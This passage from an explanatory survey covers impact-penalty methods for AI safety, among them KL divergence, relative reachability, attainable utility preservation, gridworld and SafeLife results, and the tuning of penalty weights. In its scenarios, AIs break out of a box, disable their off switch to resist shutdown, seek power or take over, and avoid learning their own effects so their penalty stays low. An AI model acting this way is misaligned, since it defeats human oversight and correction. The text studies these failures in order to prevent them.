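But two distributions can have the same shape and describe very different futures. Suppose another AI changes the four probabilities from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The numbers are the same, so a comparison of peaks and spread shows no impact. If group D contains the worlds in which a war breaks out, the AI has made war four times as likely. The comparison also fails for an AI that can predict the future almost perfectly. Whether it was on or off, it would expect a single outcome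 in each case, so both distributions would be a single spike.

The standard choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing P_X for the distribution given that the AI starts and P_¬X for the other, it is

D(P_¬X ‖ P_X) = Σ P_¬X(w) × log( P_¬X(w) / P_X(w) )

In every world possible under P_¬X, the AI stayed off. These worlds have probability zero under P_X, so the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the AI does after it starts, just as it was when R counted particles.

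Coarse-graining can remove the infinity, because each group can then have some probability in both cases. With the four groups, the divergence is about 0.0004 bits for the quiet AI and 3.7 bits for the dominating one. But coarse-graining again requires choosing variables, which the fourth measure was supposed to avoid.

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a measure with an upper limit might work instead, and mention one family, the bounded Bregman divergences. An upper limit isn't enough by itself. Half the sum of the differences, for example, never exceeds 1, but it equals 1 for any two distributions that have no world in common, so every action would still receive the same penalty.

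### The butterfly-effect debate

Most comments under Armstrong's 2012 post are about the first measure. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a penalty based on this measure would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental effects of its existence and force the world back onto its expected path. He called a huge penalty of this kind "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

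He gave the example of an oracle that answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Seeing the answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the penalty depends on what the AI expects. A sneeze may well cause or prevent a hurricane, but nobody can tell which, so the AI's estimate of the chance of a hurricane hardly changes. He compared a hurricane to a result that occurs only if an odd number of a million events happen. Changing any one event always changes the result, but someone who is unsure about the other events learns almost nothing about the result from knowing whether that one happened.

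Slight uncertainty about each of many other events makes the reader's sneeze almost useless for predicting a hurricane. Suppose there are only 1,000 other events, all independent, and the AI is 99% sure about each. Learning whether the reader sneezed then changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.98^1000, which is less than two in a billion. A commenter, wedrifid, pointed out that the change isn't exactly zero if the AI has some information about every event. Christiano answered that it shrinks exponentially with the number of uncertain events, which is also correct and matters more here. Real weather doesn't follow an odd-or-even rule, but his argument only requires it to be sensitive to many uncertain inputs.

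Wedrifid then described an effect that the AI *could* foresee. Someone asks an oracle whether a computer program will ever stop. The program is built so that the answer proves a theorem. Unknown to the researchers, the theorem is a step towards a new understanding of physics, which will lead to a new energy technology and then to one of a few large changes in society. Refusing to answer might be even worse, since it would show how significant the answer was. The oracle's goal is to change as little as possible, so it takes drastic action. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he would have used a similar case in which an answer leads a researcher to leave their partner and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

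This example shows that an AI's side effects don't always disappear into noise. It doesn't show how often such chains occur, but a more capable AI would foresee more of them.

Christiano also argued that the AI can always do nothing. In the baseline, a random event replaces the AI's output with a blank. If the AI outputs a blank itself, people react as they do in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. This answers wedrifid's point about refusing to answer, provided people can't tell a deliberate blank from an accidental one. But it only guarantees that the AI has a harmless option, and the AI may still prefer a different one.

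The AI has reason to cancel the consequences of its answer only if doing so lowers its total penalty. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and its foreseeable consequences carry a penalty of 0.5, so that answering scores 0.5 and silence scores 0. If the AI could secretly undo the consequences and reduce the total penalty to 0.1, it would score 0.9 and choose to interfere. If the machinery needed for this raised the penalty to 3, interfering would score −2, and the AI would simply answer. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the penalty can reward the use of power, but only if the measure misses most of that power.

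Armstrong relied on having enough variables to make any such machinery hard to build, though he admitted that this wouldn't protect against "some types of miracle science". He worried that the AI would be useless. Suppose the company testing the AI will publish the test results tomorrow, just before it starts selling its shares to the public. If the AI could predict how its success would affect the Dow Jones average, it would produce a blank. Armstrong therefore wanted variables that small disturbances make unpredictable but that a large intervention would shift predictably. The volatility of the share index might be better than its level. He called finding such variables "a tall order", and feared that there might not be enough of them to cover every way the AI could misbehave.

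Christiano's own version avoids most of these difficulties by measuring very little. The penalty covers only the world outside a sealed box, and only for an hour. After 30 minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except one small piece of memory. They read it only once the hour is over, so the penalty doesn't count any effects of the answer it contains.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's scheme was any different from an AI that cares only about the next hour, gives a short answer and is then blown up. As far as he could see, none of the safety came from an impact measure. Christiano called the scheme a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and said he had defended it only to show that butterfly effects weren't a fatal objection. He also warned that the AI might choose a malicious answer, or send out agents that waited for the hour to pass. His argument answers one objection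 to impact measures, but leaves open whether any of them would let an AI do useful work safely.

### Effects the AI can't foresee

Christiano's reply works because the penalty covers foreseeable impact, not actual impact. Naiff and Goel also favour this approach, noting that lifting a finger can disturb the weather, or delay a conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. An AI penalised for every such effect could never act. Penalising foreseeable effects also removes the AI's excuse for steering a hurricane into a city, because it can predict that effect.

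The AI must estimate the probability of each outcome with and without its action before subtracting one from the other. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit Florida or Texas whether or not the AI acts, but the AI knows that its action may change which state is hit. Each state's probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference is zero. If the AI instead imagined pairs of complete worlds, one with its action and one without, and measured the average distance between them, the hurricane would often hit different states in the two worlds and the penalty would be large. One formula that Naiff and Goel give for the first measure averages distances in this way, so it can penalise an AI for unpredictability that the AI did not cause.

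Yudkowsky objected that counting only foreseeable effects confuses what the AI knows with what happens. He asked whether releasing a poison into the environment would be acceptable just because the AI didn't know who would be hurt.

The size of the penalty depends partly on which variables describe the world. Suppose a chemical causes 100 extra cases of cancer in a city of a million people that normally has about 1,000 cases a year. Each person's risk rises by 0.0001, and no doctor could say which cases the chemical caused. If the variables describe only individual people's health, the AI may get almost no penalty. If they also include whether the city has more than 1,050 cases, the penalty is large, because the chemical raises the probability of that from about 6% to about 93%. The AI can foresee the number of victims without knowing who they will be, so a careful designer can deal with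 this version of the objection by including variables for totals.

Harm that the AI doesn't understand is harder to deal with. Suppose a lake's fish stocks are equally likely to rise or fall next year. A new fertiliser is certain to cause one or the other, but the AI doesn't know which. Before any test, it still gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so R is zero. If it tests the fertiliser, one probability becomes 1 and the other 0, so R is 0.5 whatever the result. The AI can therefore keep its penalty low by not finding out what its actions will do.

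A designer could calculate R from the beliefs of a better forecaster, such as the ideal reasoner in the third measure. This would catch more of the harm the AI had overlooked or chosen not to investigate. But a better forecaster can also trace more butterfly effects, and a perfect one could trace them all, which would bring back a high penalty for every action. The forecaster has to be able to predict the effects of poisons and fertilisers but not those of a sneeze, and nobody has shown how to set that limit in general.

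### Tiny chances of vast impact

A penalty can also fail because of events that almost certainly won't happen. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, which would make the penalty enormous. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making the tiny probabilities of those enormous penalties even smaller.

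Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a billion chance that its paperclip machine will lead to an impact penalty of a trillion. This adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, while the paperclip is worth only 1. If the same danger exists when the AI does nothing, the AI has a strong reason to reduce it. Halving the probability would cut the expected penalty by 500, so the AI might build defences against a very unlikely disaster. Yudkowsky's rule is that the penalty for larger impacts must not grow faster than their probability falls.

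The ratios in the third measure have a similar problem. Almost every sample of data might contain no informative traces of a quiet AI, but one in a million might include a page of its records and have a ratio of a billion. That rare sample alone would add 1,000 to the expected ratio, far more than the threshold of 10, even though an observer would almost never detect the AI.

The first measure doesn't have this problem, because it compares probabilities, and a one in a billion event can change a probability by at most a billionth. But it gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. A plan with a 1% chance of killing everyone could add only 0.01 to R, the same as the quiet AI's harmless shift between groups A and B. To treat the two differently, the designer would have to give some groups more weight than others, while keeping the weights low enough that remote possibilities didn't dominate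 the AI's decisions.

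## Measuring changes in what can still be achieved

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures all compare what the world is like with the AI and without it. Later researchers compared what an agent could still do. If a robot knocks over a vase and breaks it, the physical change is small and would hardly show up in most lists of variables. But neither the robot nor anyone else can now put flowers in the vase, carry it to another room or sell it.

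Measuring lost options fits the original purpose of reduced impact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats the design of a reward as a game with several rounds. The designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better one. An early mistake does little harm if the agent can still do well on the corrected reward. If a factory robot has already broken the only machine that makes the product, correcting its reward won't help. The designers don't know the correct reward in advance, so they want the agent to remain able to pursue many different rewards.

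### Counting the states an agent can still reach

A simple penalty could depend on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, but it would be the same for every irreversible action. A robot making an omelette has to break an egg, which already brings the largest possible penalty, so breaking every plate in the kitchen would not increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018 to solve this problem. It measures how far the agent's actions have reduced its access to all possible states, not just one. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

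reach(x, y) = γ^N

N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, no greater than 1, that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state a hundred steps away has a reachability of 0.37. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If chance affects the route, the formula uses the expected value under the best policy.

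The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

R = (1/n) × Σ max( reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0 )

The sum covers every possible state s, where n is the number of states, c is the agent's current state and b is the baseline state. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses count, so easier access to one state can't make up for losing another. If γ is 1, the penalty covers only permanent losses. With a lower γ, it also covers states that become slower to reach.

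One test world shows how relative reachability differs from a penalty for losing the starting state. A box blocks a robot's way. The robot can push it down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. The robot can push the box back from the right, but then ends up on the other side of it, so neither path lets the robot restore the exact starting state. A penalty for losing that state is therefore 1 for both paths. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the world has 100 states, and that pushing the box right puts 5 of them out of reach while pushing it into the corner rules out 60. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.05 and 0.60, so the robot has a reason to take the longer path.

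Relative reachability requires the agent to find a route between every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than small grids. They suggest using a representative sample of states. The measure also gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some than others. The designers could learn weights from human feedback, but this would reintroduce some of the work of describing human values. Finally, the measure counts only the steps to a state, so a state can seem easy to reach even if getting there would badly harm the agent.

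### How well the agent could do on other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary rewards. The agent estimates how well it could do on each reward if it switched to that goal, but it never tries to earn them. Armstrong and Levinstein also used a large set of other goals, but measured how much the AI's existence would change the expected score on each. If an AI buys a forest and leaves it alone, the expected number of trees may stay the same, but the AI can now much more easily cut them down or plant more.

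For a state s and an action a, the penalty is

R(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Both sums run over the auxiliary rewards, indexed by i. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for reward i, meaning the highest total score the agent could expect on that reward if it took action a now and then pursued the reward as well as it could. As with reachability, later scores count for less. The symbol ∅ stands for the null action, so Q_i(s, ∅) is the highest score still attainable after one step of waiting. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, ignoring its sign. The agent maximises u(s, a) − μR(s, a), where u(s, a) is its task reward for that step.

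The lower sum is the scale. Without it, counting the auxiliary rewards in pennies instead of pounds would multiply the penalty by a hundred. The scale has to be positive, so this version needs positive auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues also let the designer use the penalty for some mild action as the scale.

Suppose a workshop robot has to fetch some wire. Its two auxiliary rewards are for arranging flowers in a vase and painting a wall. If it waits, it could still score 6 on flowers and 4 on painting, so the scale is 10. The table compares three other actions, using μ = 1 and made-up figures.

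| Action | Flowers | Painting | Total change | R | u | u − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Take a master key and use a short cut | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the robot walks through the vase, the flower score falls by 6 and the painting score rises by 0.1, because it ends up slightly nearer the wall. The total change is 6.1, and dividing by 10 gives 0.61. Walking round the vase takes longer and earns a little less task reward, but its penalty is so small that the robot prefers it.

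Neither auxiliary reward depends on broken china or fetching wire. Turner and colleagues even generated their auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state an arbitrary score. They found that an agent that stayed able to earn these random rewards usually stayed able to earn the correct one too. They explain this by saying that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. For example, a robot trapped in a cupboard can do very little, whatever its goal is. If the abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random rewards before getting one that happened to protect the vase.

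Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. It has one auxiliary reward for each state, which the agent earns by reaching that state, and it doesn't penalize gains in the agent's ability to earn these rewards.

### Why gains count as well as losses

The workshop robot is penalised for gains as well as losses, even for becoming better at painting. If only losses counted, taking the master key would have no penalty and the robot would score 1, more than the 0.88 for walking round the vase. The robot would then have access to the whole building and might be harder for people to correct.

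Turner and colleagues penalise gains mainly to discourage an AI from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose a robot expects people to switch it off unless it disables the off switch. After a shutdown it could achieve nothing, so its attainable utilities would all be zero. Disabling the switch would raise them far above zero. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase, but AUP penalises it as a very large change. AUP also discourages the robot from shutting itself down when it would otherwise have stayed on, because that would be a large change too.

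The simplest form of AUP can miss this effect. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the robot stays on, γ is 0.996, and the robot has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch immediately, it can earn 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and earn 249. The difference is only 1 point because attainable utility is calculated as if the agent will collect as much reward as it can from the next step onwards. An inaction rollout is calculated as if the robot keeps waiting, so it compares a robot that stays on with one that people have switched off, and the difference is much larger.

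A penalty on gains would also apply to a robot that learns a useful skill or tidies a cluttered workshop, because either change makes it better able to achieve many goals. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes more than counting losses alone does.

### Turner's argument about power

Turner came to think that penalising gains could prevent catastrophes in general. He made the argument in *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays he finished in 2020. He defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computers and control over other people all increase power, so they also increase most attainable utilities.

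Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys most people's ability to get what they want. When the paperclip AI seizes a town's electricity supply, for example, the residents can no longer use it for their own goals. Turner proposed that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe in this way because they give the agent a reason to seek power, and called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If this is right, a designer can remove the reason for the catastrophe by penalizing gains in power heavily enough, without having to describe human values.

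The argument is about what the best plans for a goal have in common, so it assumes that the agent is good at finding such plans. It also assumes that the goal doesn't reward the harm directly. An AI told to reduce the number of sick people could score well by poisoning them, which might take very little power. The penalty must also closely track the agent's real power, including any it hands to a subagent.

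Turner ended the series by stating how likely he thought several of its claims were. He gave 75% to the claim that powerful learning algorithms, trained on arbitrary rewards, would generally produce agents that try to take over the world. He gave the conjecture 70% and, assuming it was true, was 85% confident that an idealised form of AUP would prevent catastrophe, which makes the probability of both about 60%. Designers would need an actual formula, however, and he gave only 35% to the existence of a simple one that would avoid catastrophe. For systems less capable than humans, he gave 65% to some version of AUP solving the side-effect problem across a very wide class of real tasks.

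These are one researcher's estimates from 2020, before language-model agents were in wide use. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the AUP experiments, but he has since become much more critical of using theorems about perfect maximisers to predict what trained systems will do. None of the experiments tested the conjecture, because none of the agents were capable of taking over.

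### Tests in small grid worlds

The box world comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple environments for testing eight kinds of safety problem. Each is a grid of at most ten squares by ten, and the agent moves one square at a time. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The researchers also keep a performance score that the agent never sees. In the box world, they deduct 5 points from this score if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

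Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high reward, but they pushed the box where it couldn't be moved back because that path was two steps shorter and earned 2 more points. The researchers expected this, since neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding side effects. They describe the worlds as minimal safety checks. An agent that fails them is unlikely to be safe in more complicated environments, but passing them doesn't prove that it is safe.

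Krakovna and colleagues then compared their penalties in the box world and in the sushi and vase worlds, which test for interference and offsetting. In the box world, scores ran from 0 for pushing the box into the corner to 1 for the best behaviour. An agent without a penalty scored 0, as did every agent with a penalty for losing access to the baseline state. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1, whichever baseline they used.

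They also tested whether an agent would disable its off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent never acts, agents using versions of either measure that counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that also counted gains did not. This supports Turner's reason for counting gains and shows that relative reachability can provide the same protection if one part of its formula is changed.

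*Conservative Agency* describes tests in five small worlds, each with one side effect for the robot to avoid. Depending on the world, the robot could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person walking back and forth, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet from reaching a person who was waiting for it. The robot earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but the researchers hid this deduction from the robot.

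The main agent had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a perfect model of its world, and could plan nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues compared it with versions that each differed in one design choice and with a version that learned without a model. They also tested relative reachability, penalizing only losses relative to a baseline in which the agent had never acted.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
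|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP without a model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
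| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The full version of AUP was the only agent to pass all five tests. But it also differed from the relative reachability agent in its baseline and in whether it counted gains, so the result isn't evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their other design choices. The tests are clearer evidence that each of those choices mattered in at least one world.

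Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour in the crate world, which supports the idea that abilities are correlated. This result is weaker evidence about larger worlds, because a grid with one crate has only a few dozen states, and a handful of random rewards can easily include several that depend on where the crate is.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the 2017 grid worlds, including the box world, and adds written versions of the same problems set in office software, with tasks such as moving a database. The agents receive a description of each world that leaves out what makes an action dangerous, so they have to learn this from experience.

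### Rewarding the ability to do a future task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects can matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase while crossing the room, it can't carry out a later request to put flowers in the vase.

Their method adds a bonus to the task reward instead of subtracting a penalty. The bonus is based on a hypothetical second task that starts when the current one ends, which is to reach a state picked at random from all possible states. The faster the agent could finish this second task, the larger the bonus. In a world without chance events, a task that takes N steps is worth γ^N, and the bonus depends on the average over all possible second tasks.

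In this simple form, the bonus gives the robot in the sushi restaurant a reason to take the diner's food, because some of the imagined tasks involve sushi. The researchers therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set off for the new goal, and the real one is rewarded only when both have arrived. Let N be the number of steps the real agent needs and N′ the number the idle one needs. The value of the task is then

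γ^max(N, N′)

If the diner eats the sushi while the idle agent does nothing, the idle agent can never complete a task that requires the sushi. The value of that task is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. If the idle agent could use the vase in five steps, the real agent gets full credit for being able to use it within five steps, and no extra credit for being able to use it in two.

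In a world without chance events, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove, for such worlds only, that it never rewards interference. The method mainly adds a justification for the earlier formula and a formal definition of interference. Under that definition, a bonus encourages interference if an agent with no task could do better by departing from the baseline than by following it.

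The researchers tested the method in four kinds of grid world. An agent with no bonus caused one side effect per episode in the vase world and one in the box world. In two puzzles where boxes stood between the agent and some coins, it caused two side effects with two boxes and three with three. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state prevented the side effect only in the vase world. In the other three, the task itself required an irreversible action, so the agent lost the bonus whichever path it chose and took the shortest one.

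With the exact future-task method, the agent caused no side effects in the vase world, the box world or the two-box puzzle. It also left the sushi alone, but only when the method included the idle agent. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach each state. With this estimate, the agent caused an average of 0.12 side effects in the vase world, 0.22 in the box world, 0.53 with two boxes and 1.04 with three. The three-box average was about a third of the average without the bonus, but it shows that the approximation was unreliable even with only three boxes.

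### A larger test in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley created a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can grow into complicated ones, and removing a single cell may eventually destroy a whole pattern. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn points.

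Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three of them, the agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth, for removing red cells. The task reward ignored the green patterns scattered around the grid. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

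In SafeLife, the agent first took 100,000 random steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so giving each one a random score would have produced rewards that the agent could not learn to earn. The agent spent the next million steps learning to increase the number, and then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the AUP penalty. During this last stage, the researchers slowly raised μ from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became strong. They allowed an extra million steps on one of the tasks.

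The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

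The method reduced side effects on every task and lowered the task reward on only one. This was better than many people would have expected, because avoiding damage usually takes extra effort. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, which would explain why it sometimes earned more reward than an agent trained without the penalty. An agent that already maximised reward perfectly could not have earned more by adding a penalty.

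They also tried a simpler penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells. But it earned less reward than with AUP on every task, and when yellow cells kept appearing at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. The simpler penalty therefore worked reasonably well only when the world didn't change on its own.

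Some of the results are hard to explain. Adding auxiliary rewards improved behaviour in the 2019 grids, but agents with four or eight of them did worse in SafeLife than agents with one. When the researchers replaced the number produced by the neural network with a random combination of the pixels, the penalty made little difference on three tasks but removed 48% of the side effects on the fourth. They don't know why one auxiliary reward worked so well, so it is hard to predict whether it would work in a different environment.

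The test was also easier than deployment would be, because the main comparison used the same eight layouts on which the agents had trained. Side effects tended to increase as the number of layouts grew, but even when every episode had a new layout, the AUP agent caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. When the researchers raised the final μ well above 0.5, the AUP agent stopped moving.

SafeLife is much larger than the earlier grids, but it is still a game with fixed rules and an obvious way to do nothing. It contains no people who might respond to the agent, and the agents were not capable enough to search for loopholes in the penalty. The results are good evidence that a penalty on changed options can reduce accidental damage by a simple agent, but almost no evidence about a superintelligent system that would gain from finding a way around the penalty.

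### Limits outside these worlds

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the main measures still don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a small amount of poison and another produces a large amount of oxygen, the first incurs the smaller penalty. Raising the penalty's weight, μ, eventually makes the AI close the plant, and lowering it gives the AI no reason to prefer the oxygen.

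AUP could handle this case if one of the auxiliary rewards were for catching fish downstream, because poison would reduce the attainable score and oxygen wouldn't. But the designers would have to think of including that reward. AUP could also discourage welcome side effects, such as Lindner and colleagues' example of a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The designers could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but they might make the same kinds of mistakes in these as in the task reward.

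Another weakness is that AUP measures what the *agent* can achieve, which may differ from what people can achieve. Suppose an office AI deletes a family's photographs but keeps a copy that only it can open. The family has lost the photographs, but the AI can still do everything it could do with them before, so its penalty may be close to zero. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an agent may affect distant parts of the world without changing its own attainable utilities.

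Lindner and colleagues also object to assuming that the agent does nothing after its next action. If a robot jumped over a puddle, the forecast would have it leave the ground and then make no attempt to land, so its penalty would include a fall it didn't intend. They suggest forecasting what the agent would do under its current policy instead. This would suit the jumping robot, but if a robot planned to disable its off switch on the next step, the forecast would include that plan too. Designers would therefore have to check that the change didn't bring back the problem with shutdown.

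In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) makes the more basic objection that impact measures require someone to observe the state of the environment, which is possible in a grid world but not in the open-ended settings where advanced agents work. An agent that sends an e-mail doesn't see who forwards it or what they decide to do. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take on its own, because an agent can always observe its own actions.

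He is right about the experiments, since there has been little research on impact measures for agents that see only part of their world. The formulas don't strictly require an agent to see everything. It could estimate its attainable utilities from what it does see, as people do when they judge whether a decision will limit their choices later. Overman and Bayati have since adapted the AUP formula to use other kinds of score in place of attainable utilities. But the estimate would leave out any harm the agent can't foresee. Osogami's limit avoids this problem only if short sequences of actions are safe. He assumes that developers can identify and remove harmful single actions beforehand, which is easier for a robot that can move in four directions than for an agent that can write any message it likes.

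## Setting the strength of the penalty

Nobody knows the right value of the penalty weight μ in advance, because the units of R are arbitrary. A measure based on one difference in probability ranges from 0 to 1, while one that adds up many differences may reach the thousands.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to set μ by starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it a little at a time until the AI does something useful. A designer who doesn't know the right value of μ also doesn't know how small the steps need to be. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might then take μ past the safe range and into the dangerous one. The designer would have no warning, because an idle AI behaves the same however close μ is to the dangerous range.

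### An easy case and a hard case

Suppose, for illustration, that the paperclip AI has three options. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0. A modest plan has u = 0.99 and R = 0.02. A drastic plan, which a maximiser with no penalty would choose, has u = 0.9999 and R = 0.9.

The modest plan scores 0.99 − 0.02μ, which is better than doing nothing if μ is below 0.99/0.02 = 49.5. It also beats the drastic plan if

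0.99 − 0.02μ > 0.9999 − 0.9μ

which is true when μ is above about 0.011. The AI therefore chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.011 and 49.5. The top of this range is 4,400 times the bottom, so a designer who divided μ by ten at each step could not miss it.

Now suppose the task rewards are the same, but the useful plan has R = 0.6 and the drastic plan has R = 0.605. The useful plan beats doing nothing only if μ is below 1.65, and it beats the drastic plan only if μ is above 1.98. No value of μ meets both conditions. As the designer lowers μ, the AI does nothing until μ reaches about 1.65, then switches directly to the drastic plan.

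| Case | μ | Nothing | Useful plan | Drastic plan | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0 | −1.01 | −89.00 | Nothing |
| Easy | 10 | 0 | 0.79 | −8.00 | Useful plan |
| Easy | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9898 | 0.9909 | Drastic plan |
| Hard | 2 | 0 | −0.2100 | −0.2101 | Nothing |
| Hard | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0319 | Drastic plan |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0.3900 | 0.3949 | Drastic plan |

If the designer of the second AI started with μ at 1,000,000 and lowered it by 1 at each step, the AI would do nothing for 999,998 steps, until μ reached 2. On the next step it would carry out the drastic plan. Smaller steps would only delay the plan.

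Smaller steps help if a safe range exists but is narrow. If the drastic plan had R = 0.607, the useful plan would be best for μ between about 1.41 and 1.65. Lowering μ from 2 to 1 in one step would skip that range, but lowering it by 0.1 at a time would land in it. While the AI is still doing nothing, the designer can't tell whether such a range exists.

Armstrong and Levinstein expect the mere news that the AI did something to have wide effects, so a harmless plan might have a high R. If R is the largest change in the probability of any group of worlds, that news alone might raise R to 0.6. A takeover would then increase R only if it changed some group's probability by more than 0.6.

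### What separates the two cases

We can derive a general condition for a safe range of penalty strengths. Suppose the task reward is at most 1, and some useful plan has reward s and impact M. Let C be the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan, with C larger than M.

The useful plan beats doing nothing if μ is below s/M. Even a catastrophic plan with the full reward of 1 is worse than the useful plan if μ is above (1 − s)/(C − M). There is room between these two limits if

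C/M > 1/s

With s = 0.99, every catastrophic plan must have at least about 1.01 times the impact of the useful one. The ratio is 45 in the easy case but only 1.008 in the hard case, which is too low. Useful work can therefore have a high R, as long as R is sufficiently higher for every catastrophic plan.

The required ratio is so low because the useful plan earns nearly all the reward. If the best harmless plan had only a 50% chance of success, catastrophic plans would need to have more than twice its impact, and if it had a 1% chance of success, more than a hundred times its impact. This is another reason for Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to choose a task on which the AI can easily get close to the maximum reward.

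A measure with an upper limit may not allow the necessary ratio. If R can't exceed 1, and a useful plan has R = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the formula requires every catastrophe to have an R above 1.2, which is impossible.

The designer could instead set a fixed limit on R and let the AI maximise task reward within it. In the hard case, a limit of 0.602 would allow the useful plan and rule out the drastic one. But the designer would have to set the limit between 0.6 and 0.605, and the AI would have to estimate R at least as precisely. A limit also gives the AI no reason to prefer the lower-impact of two allowed plans, so it might go right up to the limit for a tiny gain in reward.

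Both methods require the designer to know something about C, which covers catastrophes that nobody has thought of. One catastrophic plan that the measure mostly misses can bring C below M. The safe range can also change. If the AI discovers a way to seize a power supply with less measured impact, C falls, and a value of μ that worked last year may now be too low.

### Ranking low impact above the task

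Another approach is to penalize impact so heavily that no task reward can outweigh the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate scores and ranks them. Waiting for human approval comes first, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing the task.

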